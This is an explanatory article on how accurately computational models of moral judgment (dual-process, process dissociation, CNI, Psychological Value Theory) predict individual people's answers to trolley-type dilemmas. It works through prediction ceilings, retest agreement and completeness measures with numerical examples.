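# How well computational models of human moral judgment predict individual people's responses

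## Predicting one person's moral answers, and what limits the score

A computational model of moral judgment is a formal procedure that takes a description of a moral situation and predicts what people will say about it. The situation might be a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one, a stranger who wants to skip a queue, or two patients who need the same kidney. Psychologists build these models to test theories of how people tell right from wrong, and AI researchers build them so that software can predict which actions people would accept.

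Aggregate prediction estimates a group's average rating, or the share of people who give each answer. Individual-level prediction estimates how a particular person will answer a particular question, and researchers score it person by person. Many models predict groups well. Individual answers are harder to predict because people differ from one another and because the same person sometimes answers the same question differently when asked twice. Both facts limit the score any model can reach, and without knowing that limit, nobody can tell whether a score of 70% is poor or close to the best possible.

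### What a model has to predict

Moral psychologists collect several kinds of response. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) distinguishes decisions about what to do, judgments of whether an action was right or wrong, and inferences about another person's character. Participants usually give each kind of response as a yes or no, a choice between two options, or a rating on a scale. Ratings carry more information than a yes or no, but people use scales differently, so one person's 5 out of 7 may mean the same as another's 6.

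An experiment that Yu and colleagues describe shows how a model gets from a situation to an answer. A participant chooses between two packages, each with some money for the participant and some painful electric shocks for either the participant or an anonymous stranger. Let Δm be the extra money and Δs the extra shocks in the more harmful package. The model computes a relative value for that package and turns the value into a probability of choosing it:

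$$V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s, \qquad P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta V}}$$

The parameter κ is the person's harm aversion, an exchange rate between money and pain. Each person has one κ for pain to themselves and another for pain to others. The parameter β sets how steeply the choice probability changes with the difference in value between the options. This is a small feature-weight model, which adds up weighted features and converts the difference between the options into a choice probability.

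If a person with κ = 0.6 is offered a package with 10 extra units of money and 5 extra shocks, then V = 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. With β = 1, this person takes the harmful package 73% of the time, and with β = 5, 99% of the time. So two people can have the same exchange rate between money and pain but differ greatly in how predictable they are. Even a researcher who knew both parameters exactly would mispredict more than a quarter of such choices by the person with β = 1.

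### Fitting past answers and predicting new ones

Fitting a model means choosing the parameter values that best reproduce answers the researcher already has. A model with enough parameters will reproduce almost any set of answers, including patterns that arose by chance in one sample. Researchers therefore fit the model to some of the answers and test it by predicting the rest, which are called held-out data. In tenfold cross-validation, the usual version, they split the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every part.

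The difference can be large even for well-established effects. Rocca and Yarkoni (2021), in *Putting Psychology to the Test*, reanalysed data from Many Labs, a project that repeated 13 classic psychology experiments at many sites. In one experiment, participants guessed the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was far too high or far too low. Which number they saw explained 57% of the variation in guesses, both in the fitted data and in held-out participants. In another, participants said how likely they were to attend a football game on a freezing day with a ticket they had either paid for or received free. Whether the ticket was paid for or free explained 2% of the variation in the fitted data and −2% in held-out participants, meaning that the fitted model predicted worse than guessing the same average for everyone. Yet this "sunk cost" effect had replicated. When Rocca and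 Yarkoni analysed each of the 36 sites separately, the effect was statistically significant at 15, and the held-out figure was negative at 14 of those 15.

A moral model's score also depends on which data the researcher holds out for testing. If the researcher holds out scattered answers, the model still has other data on both the person and the dilemma. If whole dilemmas are held out, the model must predict answers to new situations, and if whole people are held out, it has no earlier answers from the person it is predicting. A good score on scattered answers is only weak evidence that the model would do well on either of these harder tests.

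Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that a good score on held-out data does not show whether a theory made a precise, correct prediction or was flexible enough to fit many other results. This is because the researcher still used data to choose the prediction rule. Einsiedler instead draws the parameters from values that earlier studies make plausible, without fitting them, and scores those draws for three theories of how people value gambles. For expected utility theory, the unfitted version kept 85% of the fitted version's improvement over a simple baseline, compared with 66% for cumulative prospect theory and only 3% for disappointment aversion. If researchers refit a moral theory's parameters in every experiment, its good scores could also reflect flexibility rather than precise predictions.

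Cushman (2022), in *Computational Social Psychology*, argues that mental operations are so complex and variable, compared with the simple models that describe them, that researchers seldom take the models' exact numbers seriously. On this view, formal models are useful because they make concepts clear, so psychologists have had reason not to worry much about how well they predict individuals. That is a fair defence of a model meant to explain, but it doesn't help a designer whose system must act on what a particular user would find acceptable.

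### Accuracy, correlation and the baselines to beat

Accuracy is the share of held-out answers that a model predicts correctly. For ratings, where exact matches are rare, researchers often use a version that gives partial credit for near misses. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of 19 studies of language models that imitate particular survey respondents, divides the average distance between predicted and actual answers by the range of the scale and subtracts the result from one. A predictor can score well on this measure without using any information about the person. On a scale from 1 to 7, one that always answers 4 is never off by more than 3 points out of a range of 6, so it scores at least 50%. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, it scores 71%.

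Correlation measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding the same amount to every prediction, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it, so predictions that are all 20 points too high can still correlate perfectly with the answers.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score of a predictor that contains no moral psychology. The easiest baseline is chance, which is 50% for a two-way choice. A stronger one comes from predicting the majority answer to each dilemma. A third comes from ignoring the dilemma and predicting whichever answer the person has given most often so far, such as "unacceptable".

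Predicting that a person will repeat their usual answer can be very hard to beat. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* tested the idea that people ask what would happen if everyone did the same. In one experiment, participants judged the same action in six versions, which differed in how many other people wanted to do it too. Of the participants, 55% called the action acceptable every time and 18% called it unacceptable every time, so a program that copies the first answer makes no mistakes on the other five for 73% of them. Among the remaining 27%, approval dropped mostly at the number of people where harm would begin, as the theory predicts. The average over all participants drops at the same point even though most of them never changed their answer, because constant answers don't affect where the average changes.

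### Four families of model

According to dual-process accounts, moral judgment combines a fast response, emotional in some versions and rule-like in others, with slower reasoning about good and bad consequences. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) illustrate the two processes with a shopper who doesn't take an item because stealing is wrong, and a donor who works out whether five dollars' worth of mosquito nets or chocolate would do more for children in crisis.

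On a rule-based account, people check whether an act breaks a rule, such as a ban on killing, and condemn it if it does. Their verdict should then not depend on how many people the act would help, unless the rule contains an exception.

On a contractualist account, people judge an act by what those affected would agree to, or by what would happen if everyone felt free to act that way. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues go further and treat both rules and cost-benefit reasoning as mental shortcuts to the agreement the parties would have reached by bargaining.

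Learned models are statistical models, often neural networks, trained on a large number of human judgments. The training sets the weight of each feature. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) names Delphi, a 2021 system for predicting ethical judgments of everyday scenarios, and Social Chemistry 101, a resource on social norms, as landmarks of this approach.

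None of these accounts describes a particular person. To predict what Anna will say, a researcher has to add information about her: how strong her fast response is, which rules she accepts, whom she counts as affected, or a record of her earlier answers.

### Perfect on the averages, 60% on individuals

Suppose that 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% of people say yes to four dilemmas, and that a model predicts exactly these rates. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the averages. To predict an individual's answers without any information about that person, the model can do no better than choose the majority answer each time, which is no for the first two dilemmas and yes for the last two. Those predictions are right for 65%, 55%, 55% and 65% of people, an average of 60%.

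This 60% is the population ceiling, the best accuracy a predictor can reach using the whole group's answers to each question but no information about the person. For a question with yes-rate p, the best guess is right with probability max(p, 1−p), and the ceiling is the mean of these probabilities over the questions. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, work instead with the lowest possible error rate, which is the mean of min(p, 1−p) and is 40% here. A better theory of the dilemmas cannot reduce this error, because the predictor already has all the relevant information about them, so reducing it requires information about the people.

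Correlation leads to the same conclusion if the researcher computes it on individual answers. The yes-rates have a variance of 0.0125 across the four dilemmas, while the individual yes-or-no answers have a variance of 0.25. Differences between the dilemmas therefore account for 5% of the variation in individual answers, and the model that correlates at 1.0 with the yes-rates correlates at about 0.22 with the individual answers.

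A model that returns rates of 52%, 54%, 56% and 58% also correlates perfectly with the true averages, because shifting the rates or compressing their range doesn't change the correlation. But it predicts yes to all four dilemmas and is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

Averages can even show a pattern that is absent, or reversed, in the cases that make them up. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the standard example that faster people tend to be more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster becomes less accurate. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues on six samples, in which fear and avoidance always went together across people. Within single people over time, one subgroup showed no link, and a few individuals seemed to approach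 situations more when they were afraid. These findings come from outside moral psychology, but the same logic applies there. A closer case is *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tested whether language models' choices between moral violations fit a consistent ranking. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok all passed when the researchers pooled each model's choices, but within separate sets of questions, fewer than half of each model's choices passed.

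A theory can also match people's average answer without matching how much their answers vary. A theory's parameters can represent either uncertainty about one typical person or real differences among many people, and Einsiedler scored the gambling theories under both interpretations. Under the second interpretation, expected utility and disappointment aversion could not produce as much variety as the subjects showed.

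### The ceiling for a person the model knows

Now suppose that the model has everything that anyone could know about Anna in general. Ask her one question many times, with no memory of earlier sittings, and she gives one answer with probability s and the other with probability 1−s, where s is at least one half. Call the more frequent one her usual answer to that question. (It may differ from the answer she gives most often across questions, which served as a baseline above.)

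A predictor does best by naming the person's usual answer every time. If it names that answer with probability q, it is right with probability qs + (1−q)(1−s), which reaches its maximum of s when q = 1. To beat s, it would need to know about momentary influences, such as Anna's mood, the question she has just read, or a slip of the finger. The average of s over people and questions is the individual ceiling, the best accuracy possible for a predictor that knows only each person's probability of giving each answer.

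Researchers cannot observe s directly. What they can observe is self-consistency, by asking the same question at two sittings and counting how often the answers match. The answers match if both are the usual one, which happens with probability s², or if both are the unusual one, with probability (1−s)². The expected agreement is therefore

$$a = s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

For s = 0.86 this is 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76, so Anna agrees with herself only 76% of the time, even though the best possible predictor is right 86% of the time. Retest agreement is lower because chance lapses can affect her answers at both sittings, while a prediction is compared with her answer at only one. Retest agreement is the score of a rather crude predictor that copies Anna's last answer, including any lapse.

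Many researchers divide a model's accuracy by retest agreement and present the ratio as a share of what is possible. In the example, the ideal predictor of Anna's answers would get 0.86/0.76 = 1.13, or 113% of the supposed maximum, because retest agreement is the wrong denominator. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a typical case in which simulated survey respondents had 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of the human retest benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about 82%. If every item had been a yes-or-no question and everyone equally consistent, the true ceiling would have been about 90%, and the simulated respondents would have reached 80% of it.

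An agreement rate a converts to a ceiling s = (1 + √(2a−1))/2, but only if s is the same for every person and question, which it usually isn't. If people are certain about half the questions and answer the other half at random, the average s and the retest agreement are both 75%, but the formula gives 85%. In general, the individual ceiling lies somewhere between the agreement rate and the formula's answer, so an agreement of 76% is compatible with any ceiling from 76% to 86%. Participants who remember and repeat their first answer will also look more consistent than they are, while a real change of mind between sittings has the opposite effect. In repeated ratings of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found that the overall pattern was fairly stable over short periods and that the changes that did occur did not generally come from a handful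 of participants.

The same population can produce both ceilings. If everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time (s = 0.86), the yes-rate is 65% when yes is the usual answer for about 71% of people. A model with only the group's answers gets at most 60% right, and a model with complete general knowledge of each person gets at most 86%. Knowing the person can therefore add at most 26 points. No predictor can gain the remaining 14 points without information about the moment when the person answers.

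### Completeness

A fairer way to grade a model is to ask how much of the attainable improvement it delivers. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, the working version of an article that Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan published in 2022, define completeness as

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

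where E is the expected error on new observations, the baseline is some naive rule, and the best predictor is the ideal one for the information available. A model no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%, however low the ceiling is.

Fudenberg and colleagues first used data from 179 Swiss students, who stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Predicting the lottery's expected value gave a mean squared error of 103.81, and cumulative prospect theory reduced this to 67.38. Because the students disagreed with each other, even the best single prediction per lottery, which they approximated by the mean answer in the training data, had an error of 65.58, so the theory was 95% complete. In a different task, predicting the last of eight "coin flips" that people had made up, the best published model lowered the error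 only from 0.25 to 0.2492. The attainable minimum was 0.2441, so the model achieved 14% of the possible reduction.

A theory's completeness depends on which information counts as available. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the lottery subjects into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then let the prediction depend on the group. The best attainable error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, though the comparison is rough because the grouped analysis used a different split of people and lotteries. So a theory can be 95% complete as an account of the typical person and still leave a good deal of error that only data on who is answering can reduce.

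The moral example behaves the same way. With chance as the baseline and only the dilemmas as information, the model that returns the four yes-rates is 100% complete, since it makes the whole possible move from 50% to 60%. Measured against the individual ceiling of 86%, the same model covers 10 points out of 36, or 28%. The choice of yardstick changes the impression a score leaves:

| Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement (76%) | Divided by individual ceiling (86%) | Completeness over chance (50%) | Completeness over majority answer (60%) |
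|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 58% | 0% | −38% |
| 60% | 79% | 70% | 28% | 0% |
| 70% | 92% | 81% | 56% | 38% |
| 80% | 105% | 93% | 83% | 77% |
| 86% | 113% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A coin flip scores 66% on the most flattering scale, which divides accuracy by human self-consistency. A model with 70% accuracy scores 92% on that scale, but it has covered 38% of the distance between the accuracy of always predicting the majority answer and the best achievable accuracy. The last column is the relevant one for judging how much a model has learned about individuals.

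A model can also have high completeness just because it is flexible. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes restrictiveness as the companion measure, which tests for this by fitting the model to made-up data. If the model fits the made-up data nearly as well as the real answers, it rules out few possible patterns of answers.

Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Fudenberg and colleagues compared one model of strategic play on several sets of games. It mispredicted 49% of moves in one set and 44% in another, but the ceilings also differed, and completeness was almost the same, at 68% and 67%. In a set where one move was plainly attractive, the error was 28% and completeness was 97%. A collection of easy moral dilemmas would similarly inflate a model's score. It may also fail to distinguish rival theories. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic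 discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested six neural networks on predicting how similar people find pairs of faces. The six did about equally well on randomly chosen, front-facing synthetic faces, but differed clearly on pairs that the researchers had designed to make the networks' predictions differ. The gap between the best network and the ceiling was also larger on those pairs.

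### Estimating a ceiling from few repeats

So far we have treated p and s as known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a few answers, and the estimates are biased in predictable directions.

The obvious way to estimate the population ceiling, which is to take the larger observed share of answers for each question and average over questions, tends to give too high a figure. With one answer per question, it gives 100% however much people disagree. If people split evenly on a question, the true ceiling is 50%, but the estimate from two answers averages 75%, because the answers match half the time (giving 100%) and differ half the time (giving 50%). Ten answers bring the average down to about 62%, and fifty to about 56%. Ushio and colleagues prove that this plug-in method never overstates the lowest possible error on average, which means it never understates the ceiling on average. With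 m answers per question, the bias shrinks about as fast as 1/m for lopsided questions, but only as fast as 1/√m for questions near 50/50. In their image-labelling example, with around 50 labels per picture, the bias is below 0.3 percentage points because people rarely disagree about the pictures. Moral dilemmas are a worse case because researchers often choose them for dividing people.

A researcher can also set the limit too low by learning the usual answer from some sittings and testing it on another. For s = 0.86, one earlier sitting gives 76%, which is the retest agreement. A majority vote over three earlier sittings gives 82%, and the result approaches 86% only with many sittings. Fudenberg and colleagues saw the same pattern in the lottery data, where their estimate of the best attainable error fell from 69.47 with a tenth of the answers to 65.58 with all of them. The plug-in method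 applied to Anna's two sittings would give 88%. Two sittings therefore place the true limit between 76% and 88%, which is a wide range.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, where the "noise ceiling" is the highest correlation that any model could reach with a noisy signal. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for four common estimators and checked them on simulated recordings with a known ceiling. The estimators work reasonably well when every repeat measures the same underlying signal. They tend to underestimate the ceiling when the repeats come from different people, or from one person whose state changes between sessions. For averaged responses, the shortfall is of order 1/n with n repeats. For single responses, two common estimators stay too low no matter how many repeats are collected.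 A fifth method, which extrapolates from small samples, also tends to underestimate the ceiling, and Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why models so often score above their estimated ceiling.

When there are few repeats and the signal is weak, estimators that replace negative values with zero are also biased upward, because they raise the lowest estimates but leave those that are too high by chance unchanged.

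The statistical point about correlations with brain signals also applies to the accuracy of predicted moral answers. If a researcher computes a ceiling for Anna from her agreement with other people, her stable differences from them are counted as noise. The ceiling will then be too low for a model fitted to Anna herself, and a score above it shows only that the ceiling was wrong.

Maier and colleagues recommend that researchers who have only a lower bound on the ceiling report an interval, from the raw score to the score divided by the bound, capped at 100%. Retest agreement on yes-or-no questions is such a lower bound if memory has not inflated it. If a model is 70% accurate and participants agree with themselves 76% of the time, the model has therefore reached between 70% and 92% of the individual ceiling.

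## Trolley-type dilemmas: dual-process models and their rivals

Much of the psychological research on moral judgment uses two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. Both actions kill one person to save five, but people are much more likely to approve of pulling the lever than of pushing the man.

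Researchers call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" because it favors the better total outcome, and refusal "deontological" because it respects a norm against killing. These labels describe only the answers, so someone who gives a utilitarian answer need not believe in utilitarianism, or even care much about the five people the sacrifice would save.

The most prominent explanation of the difference is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process account. As Gawronski, Ng and Dale explain in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Greene attributes utilitarian answers to controlled reasoning about costs and benefits, and deontological answers to an automatic emotional reaction to the idea of causing harm. Pushing a man involves direct physical contact, so it sets off a stronger reaction than pulling a lever does, and that reaction overrides the reasoning more often.

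The evidence for the dual-process account is mixed. Some experiments found that people gave fewer utilitarian answers when they were in a hurry or doing a second task, as the account predicts if those answers take mental effort. Several others found no effect, and a few found the opposite. Early brain-imaging studies linked utilitarian answers to regions associated with reasoning and deontological answers to regions associated with emotion, but Gawronski and colleagues point out that both kinds of answer were associated with activity in both kinds of region.

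### From a direction to a probability

Even if the dual-process account is right, it doesn't yet predict any individual's answer. Cohen and Quinlan (2025), in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, object that it predicts only the direction of an effect, such as that fewer people will push the man than pull the lever, and not its size. It also doesn't specify what activates the emotional process, or whether the two processes race each other or run in sequence.

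Researchers have often filled these gaps by inferring that if a change to a scenario makes people more reluctant to act, it must have activated the emotional process. Cohen and Quinlan object that this assumes the theory instead of testing it. They also draw on psychologist Paul Meehl's 1967 argument that more data makes it easier to catch a wrong numerical prediction, but does not similarly help refute a prediction that gives only the direction of an effect.

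The dual-process account does not give the probability that a person will choose a particular answer to a dilemma. Researchers can test how well it predicts a person's answer only after they specify numerically how strong each process is in that person.

The standard dilemmas can't supply those numbers, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, people with strong psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers than others. This is much more likely to be because they care less about doing harm than because they care more about saving lives, but either would produce the same answer in a dilemma with two options. The utilitarian option also usually requires action while the deontological option requires none, so a person who simply dislikes intervening looks like a person who follows rules.

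### Process dissociation

Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed part of this problem in 2013 by adding congruent dilemmas, in which harming someone breaks a norm and also produces the worse outcome, so both considerations favour refusing. In incongruent dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, the harm breaks a norm but produces the better outcome.

Their method, process dissociation, treats each answer as the result of up to two chance events. With probability U, the person answers according to the consequences. If that doesn't happen, then with probability D the person answers according to the norm against harm. If neither happens, the person accepts the harm. The chances of rejecting the harm are therefore

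$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. If a participant rejects harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones, then U = 0.3 and D = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71.

These figures assume that consequences get the first chance to decide the answer. If the norm goes first, the same participant has D = 0.5 and U = 0.6, and now looks more utilitarian than deontological. We can't tell from the answers which version is correct. Each version has two parameters to fit two observed rates, and reproduces them exactly whenever the participant rejects harm at least as often in congruent dilemmas as in incongruent ones, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the model.

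Process dissociation made the dual-process account easier to test, but the results were mixed. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U but not D, and that making the harm more vivid raised D but not U, as Greene's account predicts. But other studies found that people who reflect more score higher on both parameters, and that time pressure lowered D among religious participants. Neither finding fits the claim that deontological answers come from a fast emotional reaction.

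### The CNI model

In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues extended the method to separate rule-following from a dislike of intervening. Their CNI model has three parameters: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers estimate them using four versions of each dilemma.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a dilemma with four versions. You run a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can give the student a drug that will stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects will be fatal because the student has an immune deficiency, so a ban on killing counts against acting. In the other two, the virus will kill the student unless you break quarantine and send them home for treatment, so a duty to save a life counts in favour of acting.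 Within each pair, the virus kills old people and children in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether the benefits of acting outweigh the costs.

The model then works through a tree of chance events. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the person does what the norm requires. If neither consequences nor norms decide the matter, the person refuses to act with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Adding up the branches that end in action gives one equation for each version, which Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, write out as

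$$p_1 = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I) \quad \text{(ban, benefits greater)}$$

$$p_2 = (1-C)(1-N)(1-I) \quad \text{(ban, benefits smaller)}$$

$$p_3 = C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I) \quad \text{(duty, benefits greater)}$$

$$p_4 = (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I) \quad \text{(duty, benefits smaller)}$$

For a person with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, the last branch of the tree adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21 to the probability of acting in every version of the dilemma. When acting is banned but its benefits outweigh its costs, this person acts with probability 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51. Under the same ban, the probability is 0.21 if the benefits are smaller than the costs.

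For comparison, *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* gives estimates from a real sample, with all participants pooled: C = 0.12, N = 0.25 and I = 0.45. Putting both sets of values into the equations gives these probabilities:

| Version | Ben acts | Best guess about Ben is right | Pooled sample acts | Best guess about a participant is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, benefits greater | 51% | 51% | 48% | 52% |
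| Ban, benefits smaller | 21% | 79% | 36% | 64% |
| Duty, benefits greater | 79% | 79% | 70% | 70% |
| Duty, benefits smaller | 49% | 51% | 58% | 58% |
| Average | 50% | 65% | 53% | 61% |

So a researcher who knew Ben's three parameters exactly would predict 65% of his answers overall, but would do only about as well as chance in the two versions where the norm and the consequences conflict.

Parameters estimated from real answers are also uncertain. The original set has 24 dilemmas, so Ben answers only six of each version. Liu and Liao propose estimating C by simple subtraction, as the average of p₁ − p₂ and p₃ − p₄. For Ben, whose true value is 0.3, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so about a third of the time it would fall below 0.11 or above 0.49. This is why researchers at first estimated the parameters only for groups. According to *To kill or not to kill*, a later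 team doubled the set to 48 dilemmas to make it more suitable for studying individual differences. That reduces the standard error to about 0.13, which is still large compared with 0.3.

Liu and Liao also object to the tree itself. They argue that a person who considered consequences first, and norms only if consequences didn't settle the matter, would never feel torn between them, so people must weigh both at once. The order does affect the parameter values. If norms come first, C = 0.42 and N = 0.28 give the same four probabilities for Ben as C = 0.3 and N = 0.4 did when consequences came first. Ben therefore seems to care more about consequences when norms come first, and more about norms when consequences do. This matters for describing his values but not for forecasting his answers.

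Researchers have learned things from the model that they could not learn from the standard dilemmas. People with strong psychopathic traits are less sensitive to consequences than others, less sensitive to norms and less reluctant to act. In two experiments, a distracting task made participants more reluctant to act without changing C or N, which doesn't fit the idea that weighing consequences takes special effort. Gawronski and Ng analysed the answers of 702 Polish participants to the original trolley cases. C was more closely related to answers in the switch case and N to answers in the footbridge case, which may partly explain why people treat the two differently.

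People are less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act when asked what they would do than when asked whether an action is acceptable, so a model fitted to one question may not predict answers to the other well. Background information about a person may also help very little in predicting their responses. Liberals are more sensitive to consequences (C) than conservatives, but the correlation is only 0.12 to 0.13, so political orientation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in C.

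### Stable parameters and changeable answers

Estimating people's parameters is of little use unless they are stable over time. Luke and Gawronski tested a sample of American online workers twice, one month apart. For this study, Gawronski and Ng report correlations between the two sessions of 0.81 for C, 0.84 for N and only 0.41 for I. Estimates of I were also less consistent across dilemmas than estimates of C and N, which partly explains its lower correlation.

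A correlation of 0.81 means that people who are more sensitive to consequences than others one month usually still are the next. Their individual answers may still change, because each parameter summarises many answers and changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and to judge them again about a week later. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and those that changed moved by nearly two points. In 14% of cases the participant crossed the midpoint and reversed the verdict, and in another 11% moved onto the midpoint or off it. Reversals ranged from 8% for a transplant dilemma to 20% for the least stable dilemma. The correlation between the two sets of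 ratings averaged 0.66.

Roughly 84% of verdicts stayed the same, excluding those of people who moved onto or off the midpoint. By the conversion for yes-or-no questions, the individual ceiling is therefore between 84% and 91%.

The third round of the study suggests that most people who changed their ratings did not have good reasons to do so. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again a week later, although a considered change of mind should have lasted. Only about 17% of the changed ratings came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a scenario or discussing it. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking hardly predicted who would change their ratings.

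Much of what the CNI tree treats as chance is probably a stable reaction to a particular dilemma. Ben might always approve of torture to find a kidnapped child and never approve of taking organs from a dying patient, and the model would record this as acting half the time. All six of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas set a ban on killing against greater benefits, the version in which Ben acts 51% of the time. If he made a fresh random choice at each sitting, he would reverse his answer in half of the cases. Real people reversed theirs in only 8% to 20%, though this is probably partly because some of them have more extreme parameters than Ben.

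Luke and Gawronski's figures fit this reading. C and N correlated more strongly across a month than the agreement between different dilemmas on a single occasion would predict. This should happen if people keep the same dilemma-specific reactions from one month to the next, though memory of earlier answers could have the same effect. If the reactions are real, 65% is the limit for a predictor that knows only Ben's parameters and the version of the dilemma. A predictor that also knew how Ben reacts to organ donation or torture could do better.

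### Baron and Goodwin's objections

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argued in 2020 that the CNI model does not measure what its labels suggest. They said that a reluctance to act is one cause of deontological answers, not an alternative to them, because "first, do no harm" is itself a moral rule. They also asked participants which rule, if any, applied in some of the dilemmas. Many named rules that conflicted with the ones the dilemmas' designers had in mind.

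Their other main complaint was about answers that go against both the norm and the greater good. Ben gives such answers 21% of the time in the second and third versions. Baron and Goodwin suspected that people who answer this way either disagree with the researchers about the norm or the better outcome, or aren't paying attention. They also argued that the order of C and N in the tree is arbitrary and that changing it leads to inconsistent conclusions.

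In a published reply, the model's developers conceded that reluctance to act can count as deontological, that their labels could mislead, and that the order of C and N is arbitrary. But they found that reversing the order changed the statistical significance of only 3 of 24 comparisons and the direction of none. They added that Baron and Goodwin reached a different conclusion because their reanalysis used process dissociation instead of the CNI model.

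The developers responded to the disagreement about rules by saying that the model describes patterns of answers and doesn't require anybody to think consciously about a norm. The model had failed to fit the data in only 2 of 23 published studies, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the equations have three parameters for four rates. The test of fit therefore mainly checks one equality, p₁ − p₂ = p₃ − p₄, which means that greater benefits must raise the rate of acting by the same amount whether a ban or a duty applies.

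In their reply, the developers also checked each dilemma individually, and one of the original six, about an abduction, failed. In six of eight studies, answers to it did not depend on whether a ban or a duty applied, and in the other two they shifted in the wrong direction. The developers recommended dropping this scenario and showed that their earlier results barely changed without it.

This is a good defence for group averages, which change little if one scenario in six doesn't work as intended or a minority of participants see a different rule. It is less reassuring for predicting one person. If Ben thinks a duty applies where the researchers see a ban, the model will keep getting that scenario wrong for him, even if it fits everyone else well.

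### Psychological Value Theory

Dale Cohen and colleagues reject dual-process models. According to their Psychological Value Theory, which Cohen and Ahn first applied to moral dilemmas in 2016, people make moral choices the same way they choose between any two things of different value. They compare how much they value the lives at stake and try to save those they value more.

The researchers first measure the values separately from any dilemma. They tell participants that a chimpanzee is worth 1,000 points and ask how much other items, such as a nun, a thief or an astronaut, are worth in comparison. Each participant rates each item once, and the spread of ratings across many participants serves as the item's value distribution. The more the distributions of two items overlap, the harder it should be to choose between those items.

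An evidence-accumulation model then describes the decision itself. The decision-maker repeatedly draws one random value from each distribution and takes a step towards the option with the higher draw, until the steps reach a boundary on one side or the other. The boundary reached determines the choice, and the number of steps determines how long the choice takes.

In a simplified version, suppose that a person who is about to die wins 55% of the draws against a bystander, and that each boundary is five steps from the start. The decision-maker then saves that person 73% of the time, after 23 steps on average. If that person wins 70% of the draws, the decision-maker saves them 99% of the time, after 12 steps on average. If the two are equally matched, each is saved half the time, and the decision takes 25 steps on average. Close choices should therefore be slower and harder to predict.

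The model can represent a reluctance to intervene in one of two ways. A start-point bias begins the walk nearer to the "do nothing" boundary. In the 55% example, moving the start two steps that way lowers the chance of a rescue from 73% to 52%. With an evaluation bias, the condemned person's draw must beat the bystander's by some margin to count as a step towards acting.

Most evidence-accumulation models, including the drift-diffusion model, estimate the strength of the evidence from the choices they are meant to explain. Psychological Value Theory takes it from separate ratings, so it has less freedom to fit whatever people choose.

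Cohen and Quinlan tested the theory on students who each made well over a hundred such choices in 40 minutes. Saving one person meant that another would be killed, in some versions by the student. In the first experiment, students acted in 38% of trials, although the person they could save was the more valued one in about half. Whether the killing involved strangling made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the view that personal force triggers an emotional veto. But the words "you must strangle" may not have stirred much emotion in the middle of a long series of near-identical sentences.

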